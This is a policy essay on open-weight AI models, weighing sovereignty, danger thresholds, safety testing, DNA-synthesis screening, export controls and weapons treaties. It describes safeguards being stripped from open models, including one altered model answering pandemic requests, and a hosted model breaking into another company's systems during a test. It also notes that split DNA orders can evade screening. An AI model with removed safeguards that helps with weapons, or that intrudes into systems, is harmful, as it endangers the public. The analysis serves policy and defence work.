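Outside the United States, supporters often base their case only on the risk of dependence. They argue that a country that rents access to AI can lose it overnight, and that only possessing the weights protects against this.

The June shutdown made this argument much more persuasive in Europe. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes the shutdown as the first effective use of an American "kill switch" over foreign access to AI. Within days, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note that treated the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that the company exists to keep AI "outside of centralized control exercised by states or corporations", as The Next Web reported.

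The shutdown was not aimed at Europe, but that does not help a customer whose system stops working. According to an analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Americans lost the models too, and export control may have been the only legal tool available.

Chinese leaders put more weight on fairness between rich and poor countries. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source and sharing, and warned against "new historical injustice" in AI. He called for measures against malicious use, but also for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), had earlier proposed cross-border open-source communities with technical safety guidelines. The plan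 called for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, a wording that would allow countries to withhold a dangerous model.

Open-weight models appeal to governments that could not afford to train a leading model themselves. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes Chinese open models as an attractive alternative to a contract with an American provider for countries that want more control over vital technology. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, doubts how much autonomy these countries will get, since adopting the models ties them to technical designs and hardware requirements set in China. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

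A country that holds a model's weights can count on keeping only that version, which is why Sharma expects countries to stay dependent on their supplier. China's draft export controls support this view. They would restrict the deployment of some models abroad but let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, a kind of access that Beijing can later cut off.

The sovereignty argument also supports the weapons commitment less than the American argument does. It gives a reason to accept some risk, but no reason to think that publishing weights reduces it. If foreign governments can't switch off a hospital's copy of a model, they also can't switch off a copy used to make weapons.

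### If users can remove the safeguards

The main objection to the claim that leadership lets a country shape safeguards is that these achieve little if the people most likely to misuse a model can remove them. Removal sometimes takes only minutes, according to a Tech Policy Press article on government risk reviews. In one demonstration, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model for help in starting a pandemic, and it answered. This showed that the model's refusals had been removed, but not that the answer would have worked.

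One reply is that controls on hosted models do not stop people planning attacks either. Another article in Tech Policy Press points out that a provider can cut off only its own customers, and they can switch to an open model. This is a fair criticism of relying only on controls on hosted models, but it does not show that publishing a more capable model is harmless.

Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that lack of the information a model can provide is not the main obstacle to making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A weapon-maker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, so Frank wants Congress to strengthen biosecurity directly. If Frank is right, the ability to remove a model's safeguards matters less than critics fear. But the advantage of better American safeguards would also matter less, which would weaken a large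 part of the security case for American leadership in open models.

Hedlin accepts the objection, and for that reason wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. American researchers would look for ways to take dangerous capabilities out of models and build safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Hedlin thinks they are best placed to do this because the country has a great deal of talent and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. The methods would then spread abroad through new American models. The United States could also share these methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

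Hedlin proposes three measures:

- The government would promise in advance to pay American developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is far more than the $152 million behind Ai2's project.
- Federal agencies that need to adapt models and run them on their own computers would prefer secure, capable American open models to closed ones.
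- Companies with leading closed models would consider selling "distillation rights", which would allow American open-weight developers to train their models on the closed models' answers.

He also expects leadership to help diplomacy. If the United States and China both publish leading open models, a safety agreement would bind them in comparable ways, but if only China does, Beijing could see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry.

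Hedlin's plan addresses the objection better than the industry letter does, because it ties public money to safety and would give Washington influence it now lacks over releases. But the plan depends on safeguards that survive modification. If research fails to produce them and the payments go ahead anyway, the government will have paid to spread more capable models whose safeguards users can still remove.

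Leading AI companies want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each only after passing an independent risk evaluation. Supporters of American leadership could accept the evaluation requirement, but it means that a sufficiently dangerous model would stay closed even if a Chinese competitor were about to publish one.

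## The case for open release only below a danger threshold

Some people want governments to support open release only below a danger threshold, a level of capability above which nobody should publish a model's weights. Promoting models below the threshold is compatible with the commitment against weapons assistance, because those models could not seriously help someone make a weapon. If a more capable model's weights were published, that help would be permanently available to everyone. Promoting such a model would therefore conflict with the commitment, which the government has to put first.

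This view has supporters in the United States, China and Europe, though in Europe it comes from a Brussels think tank and not from the French government. Supporters disagree about where the threshold should be, who should set it and what should happen to a model that exceeds it.

### Testing open and hosted models alike

The most prominent American supporter is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign the industry letter against restrictions on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". American officials were reportedly considering whether to bar US companies from using Chinese models, which Amodei thought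 would do nothing to prevent attacks, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei would instead require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted. Evaluators would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and whether it shows signs of pursuing aims its developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry more risk, but he wants to settle the matter with test results. He also doubts the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders, especially in biology, where he expects a defence to take years.

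Amodei's plan needs one threshold for deciding which models to test and another for deciding which results are too dangerous. Anthropic's proposed threshold for testing covers models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, or made by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*. It would probably not cover a hobbyist who retrains a published model. In July Amodei did not say who would decide which results were too dangerous. In a June essay, he had compared leading models to aircraft and written that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards, but the release of open weights cannot be reversed.

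Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is more explicit about what should happen to models that fail a review. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he wants the government to put open and closed models through the same review and ban any that fail. His main example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a hosted model, got into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thinks publishing the weights should not exempt the new version from the tests.

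Critics reply that reviewing open models is pointless when users can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right, but his answer does not settle what evaluators should test. If they test with refusals in place, an open model and a hosted one may both pass, although anyone can remove the open model's refusals at home. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes different thresholds for hosted access and for the release of weights, with stricter checks before weights are released, though its author is unsure of the details.

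The two ideas are compatible if evaluators apply the same danger threshold to every model but test each one in the form a misuser could obtain. They would test a hosted model through its provider's interface and an open-weight model after worst-case fine-tuning. The same model might then be safe enough to offer as a hosted service but too dangerous to release openly.

### Enforcing a ban

MacCarthy thinks a ban on a dangerous open model could work better than critics expect. Most people would get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would push the model into the underground markets where stolen credit cards are sold. He compares this to gun control, which many countries enforce even though some criminals keep their guns.

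The comparison works for ordinary misuse, where fewer copies mean less harm, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons because one group with one copy might be enough for an attack. MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and data centres are the real difficulty. He wants the US government to make safety tests a condition of access to the American market, partly to give China a reason to cooperate. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China may agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it is in its interest too.

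*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy paper on the website uncensorable.ai, proposes four levels of US intervention to deal with dangerous Chinese models. Three of them would apply only if the US government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk, for example after standardised tests of capabilities useful for weapons. The paper's author hopes that safeguards for open models will become strong enough to make all of these interventions unnecessary.

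### Tiers in Brussels and Beijing

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose several degrees of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Most models would stay open. If a leading model exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as they apply for access to medical data at UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, without getting its weights. If no form of release was safe, the model "must not be released at all".

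They want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting the thresholds and designing the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Formal international standards would follow. They admit that progress may eventually put some models beyond any safe tier, leaving most of the world without access to those models. At present, each developer decides alone what thresholds and tests to use. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type into its models, but no tests for dangerous capabilities.

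Chinese scholars have proposed something similar. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-tier scheme at a meeting organised by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Cheung and Wang describe the tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would register it with the regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
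- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within a strictly controlled scope.

The state would decide which tier a model belonged to. Chen's scheme would protect China's technological position as well as its safety, so Beijing could presumably withhold a harmless model because it gave Chinese industry an advantage. It could also allow the release of a model that endangered other countries more than China.

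Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants the government to draw up a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone find weaknesses in computer systems or work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons. Of all these proposals, Huang's comes closest to the wording of a weapons commitment.

Neither scheme had become law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026, although the commerce ministry has since drafted export controls on some AI technologies. In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* cautioned that the tiers were one unofficial proposal and that officials had decided nothing. But by late July the idea had spread beyond universities, and a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a national audience.

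Beijing may already have an unwritten threshold. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable. He expects it to restrict open releases only when dangers it cannot otherwise reduce outweigh the gains to China's economy and reputation. Proof that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might change officials' minds, but they might require developers to remove key information from the training data instead of closing the models.

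### One model under two schemes

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron for hospitals and software firms and wants to publish the weights. Evaluators retrain it to be as dangerous as they can make it, but it still gives no more help with biological or chemical weapons than a university library. It is good at programming, and it finds common security flaws about as well as tools that anyone can already download.

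Huang's list would bar publication of Heron because people could use it to find weaknesses in computer systems, even though other tools find the same ones. Özcan and colleagues would instead have evaluators ask whether publication was safe under present conditions. Under that test, Heron would probably stay open, because software owners already have to fix the flaws that existing tools can find.

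A year later the company finishes Heron 2, which is much better at biology. It refuses dangerous requests, but after retraining it gives amateurs substantial help with a biological weapon. It would also speed up vaccine research. Huang's list would again bar publication. Özcan and colleagues would also keep the weights from the public, but might let some vaccine researchers download them or use the model in a sandbox.

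Huang's list is easier to apply, but it would cover a great many ordinary programming models. The tiers keep more of the benefits but rely much more on the evaluators' judgement. They also rely on every approved researcher to guard the weights, since one leaked copy would do as much damage as publication.

The company might be able to make Heron 2 safe enough to publish. Amodei cites research on training a model in modules that developers can switch on or off. In *Modular pretraining enables access control*, AE Studio and Anthropic report that one model trained this way can behave much like several models, each trained without one category of dangerous data. In principle, a company could publish such a model without its most dangerous module. But the researchers call the work preliminary, and their largest model had 5 billion parameters, about 1/200 as many as Mistral's Large 4.

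### How much danger is too much

Most of these proposals assume that a model is too dangerous to release openly if it substantially helps amateurs make biological weapons. A 2025 online essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, challenges this assumption. Its author estimates that publishing such models would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Covid killed about 30 million people by the essay's count, so an extra 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic on that scale would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. The author thinks the extra chance is somewhat higher and stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

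The essay nevertheless concludes that the benefits of publication probably outweigh these deaths. It puts the chance that AI systems will one day take control from humans at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to prevent this and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay would set the threshold higher, at models that greatly speed up AI research, can copy themselves and survive without human help, or can speed up the development of new biological weapons. If publication were not expected to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, the essay would consider it harmful even at the lower level.

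One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, a government could withhold the most capable models and lose little of the research benefit. The essay's argument is also hard for a government to use. Someone who weighs all the consequences can accept deaths from biological weapons in return for a smaller risk elsewhere, but a state that has promised not to help anyone acquire those weapons is less free to make that tradeoff.

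### Setting the threshold in time

A threshold works only if a government sets it before anyone publishes a model that exceeds it. Özcan and colleagues warn that, without systematic testing, people may not learn that a model was too dangerous until someone has misused it.

Hosted models' lead over open ones offers some protection. Webster reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that the best Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the best American ones. Several Chinese experts told him that the Americans would therefore probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next open release. But six months is not long to agree on a threshold, and there would be no such warning if an open-weight developer took the lead in a field such as biology.

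When the evidence is unclear, there is good reason to set the threshold low, because a company can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. Wrongly withholding a model still loses the company sales and delays some research, and governments that set a low threshold would keep some harmless models from their own hospitals and start-ups.

### What tests can miss

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* shows what a serious test involves. Researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them while it had access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level for biological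 risk.

This is good evidence of what one team could get out of one model in August 2025, but a team with better data or more money might have got further. The comparison with o3 is also in some doubt. Earlier that year, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* had put the chance that o3 itself could exceed such a threshold, if testers drew out its full capabilities, at perhaps 35%. Özcan and colleagues criticise the comparison for another reason. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by whether it was substantially more dangerous than existing models, and Özcan and colleagues call this "a moving target" because existing models keep improving. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

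Even a perfect test could not cover tools that do not exist yet. The two security firms that matched some of Claude Mythos's results with older open-weight models apparently succeeded in large part because of how they used those models. Someone might do the same in biology with a model that passed its test two years earlier.

A government could keep testing models after their release. NTIA's *Policy approaches* (2024) describes a policy of continuously checking for unacceptable risk and building the capacity to respond. These checks would reveal when an old model had become dangerous. The government could not recall the model, so it would have to warn people, improve its defences or make the materials needed for a weapon harder to get.

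### Who gains from the line

Anthropic earns its money from hosted models and earns nothing when a customer runs an open model instead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics accused the company of protecting its business after it declined to sign the July letter. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who co-signed the Action Plan, has warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

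Amodei replied in July that he opposes a ban on Chinese models. He said a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

This is a good answer to the charge that he wants a ban. It is less convincing about compulsory tests, which could favour hosted models even under identical rules, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. Amodei's July statement also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against companies that copy American models by training on their answers. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His commercial interest is a reason not to let Anthropic set the threshold, but it does not make the argument for a threshold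 wrong. MacCarthy and the Centre for Future Generations also want dangerous models kept closed, and neither sells access to such models.

Governments have interests too. If Beijing weighs danger against economic gain, as Webster expects, it will accept more danger from models that bring China more customers. MacCarthy thinks open models escaped the American review partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies. Fudan University's practical explanation is that companies such as OpenAI control their models' weights and release dates, so the government can test the models early. But an open-weight developer controls its weights until it publishes them, so the government could test its models early too.

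France has a similar conflict of interest over Mistral. An official who found a new Mistral model too dangerous to publish would be ruling against the government's own investment, so other countries might reasonably want an independent evaluator to check a decision to allow release. Blocking publication would not necessarily ruin the company, because Mistral could still sell the model as a hosted service.

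## The case for controlling materials and laboratories instead of model releases

A government could also try to keep its commitment against weapons assistance without assessing any model. If Frank is right that a weapon-maker needs materials, equipment and skill as well as information, a state can stop a weapon by guarding the first three, whatever information its maker has. On this view, the state can promote open-weight models without breaking its commitment, as long as it controls those other requirements.

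Nobody can take back published weights, but a supplier can refuse an order for DNA, and customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals. These controls can stop someone whether they got help from an American model, a Chinese model or a library book, so the government does not have to predict what derivative models will be able to do.

The argument assumes that a weapon-maker has to complete every step, so blocking one is enough. Blocking one step may not be enough if AI can help someone get past every barrier. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that advances in AI now affect nearly every step of developing a biological weapon, including getting the materials. If a model can help someone get past a supplier's checks, controls on materials become less effective.

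How well material controls work also depends on the weapon. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, and inspectors have tracked both for decades. Many chemical weapon precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so officials have to judge the buyer as well as the substance. Biological weapons are harder still to control this way, because organisms multiply and a small sample may be enough.

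### Export controls on goods and on models

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that people cannot easily avoid and that a government can monitor.

Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that controls on digital goods have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. According to Just Security, controls on chip-making equipment still cause meaningful costs and delays, although they can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

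The US government later lifted its June order against Anthropic's models. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that this showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards by then, so the order may have achieved something.

### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

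Some opponents of restriction think it could make matters worse. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, compares three policies:

- A government restricts open models and offers nothing in their place. Users move to informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where oversight is minimal.
- It restricts open models but subsidises access to monitored cloud services. More people stay where auditors can see them, though those determined to avoid oversight still leave.
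- It lets weights circulate widely and builds safeguards into the chips that run them. Gomes prefers this policy.

The evidence for the first outcome is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. These examples involve hardware controls and workplace rules, so neither shows what happens when a government restricts open weights.

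Even if Gomes is right about most users, that has little bearing on weapons. A hospital does not become more dangerous by switching to a foreign provider. The people who matter for a commitment against weapons assistance are those who would try to avoid oversight under any of the three policies.

Gomes's alternative is to control AI through computing power. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, check in with an authority periodically, and lose some capability if they missed a check. This could work for large-scale computing, because a handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced chips. It would do little about a small model on a home computer, and Gomes accepts that removing a model's refusals takes negligible computing power. Older chips without the safeguards would also stay in use for years.

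One of Gomes's proposed rules would tie the most capable models to approved machines so that nobody could copy them without permission. Such models would hardly be open-weight in the usual sense, so Gomes's position on these models is close to that of people who want a danger threshold.

### Export rules that hinder safety tests

Controls on information can also hinder biosecurity. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how American export rules slow the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an American tester in Manhattan shows a Canadian colleague a model's answer about a controlled toxin, the law may treat this as an export to Canada.

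Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreigners, and a licence to involve them in testing can take a month or more. Competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company can delay its model, exclude foreign experts or risk breaking the law.

The Commerce Department's rules often require no licence for nationals of the Australia Group's 43 members, which cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules on military technology are stricter and require authorisation for almost any foreigner. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

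Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep the export rules but add clear guidance and a narrow exemption for approved testers. A company could be responsible for an illegal export if its model gave controlled information to foreign users, which is a good reason to test the model first. Their argument therefore supports better-designed export rules more than it supports leaving releases alone.

### DNA screening and the Action Plan

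Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most developed control on biological materials. Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence, or print it themselves on a benchtop machine. A supplier that screens orders compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and investigates or reports suspicious orders. Mehta and Hopkins, who work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, consider DNA synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. They cite work by Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation that also evaluated more than 200 other physical chokepoints.

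For years, DNA suppliers could choose whether to screen orders. In 2006 a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly, and large manufacturers later agreed on common checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The Biden administration's 2024 framework required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

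That July, the White House included biosecurity in the same Action Plan that promoted open models. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, lists its measures. Apart from CAISI's tests of leading models, these matter most for weapons:

- Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' word.
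- OSTP would bring officials and companies together to work out how suppliers could share data about suspicious customers.

None of these measures limits the publication of weights. The White House took a similar approach. It encouraged open releases, tested some models and applied its binding biosecurity requirements to laboratories and their suppliers.

### What American law requires in late 2026

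The White House issued the new screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains the main rules. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, send orders above a minimum length to a verified screening service, and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

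The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test screening services by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mainly vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

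The government has also tightened its rules for laboratories. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports on a July policy that treats some research as too risky to pursue. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work.

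The largest gap in the screening policy is that it covers only people and organisations with federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. This figure probably understates the gap, since someone secretly building a weapon is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy stops such a person only if suppliers screen all their customers. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

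Congress could close the gap. Bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, had bipartisan support but had not become law when NTI wrote in mid-November. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June calling for compulsory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support carries more weight because they would have to do the screening.

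### The European Union, China and everyone else

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in a draft biotechnology law. The rule would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, whoever the customer is, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. The proposal is broader than the American policy, but it does not oblige suppliers to screen until it becomes law.

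China has no national policy on screening gene synthesis orders. BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major Chinese suppliers, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest that they screen orders. This promise is useful, but it does not cover other suppliers.

Screening is patchy in much of the rest of the world. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers had publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without saying so. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could fill part of the gap, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American buyers, who account for 30–40% of purchases. They estimate that rules covering the whole American market, unlike the November policy, could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

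States may also lack the will to regulate technologies such as DNA synthesis, which private companies mostly control. In *Voluntary Weapons Control*, van der Kley (2026) argues that states have limited interest in doing so because biological weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield.

### What screening misses

The main objection is that a determined person could get around such an incomplete system. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who strongly support screening, have identified several weaknesses:

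- A customer can split a dangerous order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Hopkins wants an independent body to run a shared database that would detect this, which would probably need money from Congress.
- Tools that compare orders with a list of known threats may miss new sequences designed with AI. NIST is working on tests of what a screening tool can actually detect, which should age better than a list.
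- Mistrust between the United States and China makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers.

The November policy has not removed all of these weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but warned that split orders could still succeed, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), which summarises reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

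Supporters reply that imperfect screening is still worthwhile. Each check slows an attack and makes it more likely to be noticed, and a lone amateur has fewer ways around it than a state does. For supporters such as Sentinel Bio, success by 2030 would mean more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

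They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. This may be difficult in the United States, where the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains. A supplier missing from the list may still screen its orders, but an attacker would know to try the unlisted suppliers first.

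The reply is a good reason to build the system, but a weaker one to ignore model releases in the meantime. A government that relies on controls over materials needs them to work before a dangerous model is public. The American policy will not be in full force until late 2027, the European law is still a proposal, and China has no rule. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

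### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack has no step comparable to ordering DNA. The attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a flaw in someone's software, and an open-weight model can run on the same computer.

One reply is that governments can control the points where AI systems connect with the rest of the world. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists cloud services, identity systems, monitoring and security tools among these points. Cloud companies can watch for customers who rent computers for an attack, but they cannot see a model running on the attacker's own machine. Sites that host models could refuse the most dangerous ones, though an article in War on the Rocks notes that the sites' legal responsibility is unsettled.

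If a government has promised to prevent help with serious cyberattacks as well as with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, controlling materials and laboratories does not cover the cyberattacks. The remaining controls against those protect targets such as banks and hospitals, which can check who is logging in, watch for unusual activity and fix flaws quickly.

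## What governments have promised and what it obliges them to prevent

The United States, China and France have promised to stop people from making weapons and never to help them do so. Controls on materials may be enough to keep the first promise, but not the second. All three countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds them like every other UN member. None of these four texts mentions AI. Whether they cover a published model depends on their wording on whom a state must not help and what it must prevent.

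### Biological weapons

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, commits each member never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. Model weights are not agents, toxins or weapons of this kind, so a state does not breach Article I by publishing them. Members have agreed at review conferences that the article covers new developments in every relevant field of science. A toxin designed with an AI model would therefore be as illegal as an older one held for the same purpose.

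Under Article III, a member must not transfer banned agents, weapons or equipment to any recipient, but a general-purpose model is hard to fit into any of those categories. A member must also not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce states, groups of states or international organisations to make or acquire the banned items. This wording is broad enough to include help from software, but read literally, it does not cover help to a lone amateur.

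UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, describes the ban as covering help to "anyone", which is wider than the treaty's wording. The treaty's members have partly adopted this wider meaning by declaring at review conferences that Article III covers any recipient, including those inside a country. Courts take such agreements into account when they interpret a treaty. Although it would be odd to do so in public, a government could still argue that the ban on assistance is as narrow as before, because the word "recipient" comes from the ban on transfers.

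Under Article IV, each member must take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the making of these weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. This duty applies to the people making the weapons, regardless of where they got help. If someone in Peru used an American model to turn a pathogen into a weapon, Article IV would oblige Peru to stop the work, but would oblige the United States to do so only if the person was under American jurisdiction or control.

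The convention also provides some support for openness. In Article X, the members promise to exchange scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes as fully as possible. A government that publishes a model for medical research can argue that it is keeping this promise.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the broadest ban on assistance. In Article I(1)(d), each member promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids, and "anyone" clearly includes a lone amateur.

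Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids states to do, and to extend the law to its citizens abroad. Assisting is one of the forbidden acts, so every member needs a law against helping someone make a chemical weapon. The American law punishes people who assist "knowingly". A developer who adapted a model for a customer he knew was planning a poison gas attack would break that law, but one who published a general model and never heard of the attacker almost certainly would not.

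The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the narrowest ban on assistance. The United States, China and France are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, and Article I forbids them to help a non-nuclear-weapon state in any way to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It also forbids them to transfer the weapons themselves to any recipient, but the ban on assistance does not cover help to a terrorist group.

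### Resolution 1540

The Security Council closed much of this gap in 2004. It adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which, as Chatham House explains, allowed it to lay down binding rules. The resolution concerns non-state actors, meaning individuals or organisations that act without any state's lawful authority, and it covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States have three main duties:

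- They must not provide "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to make, acquire or use these weapons.
- They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to do so, or to assist or finance others who do.
- They must set up controls at home to prevent proliferation, including export controls and controls over "related materials".

The first duty covers "any form of support", which could include software, but only when the support goes to actors who are attempting to get a weapon. A free download goes to everybody, including a handful of such actors. The hardest question in the text is whether this counts as support to them, and the Council did not answer it.

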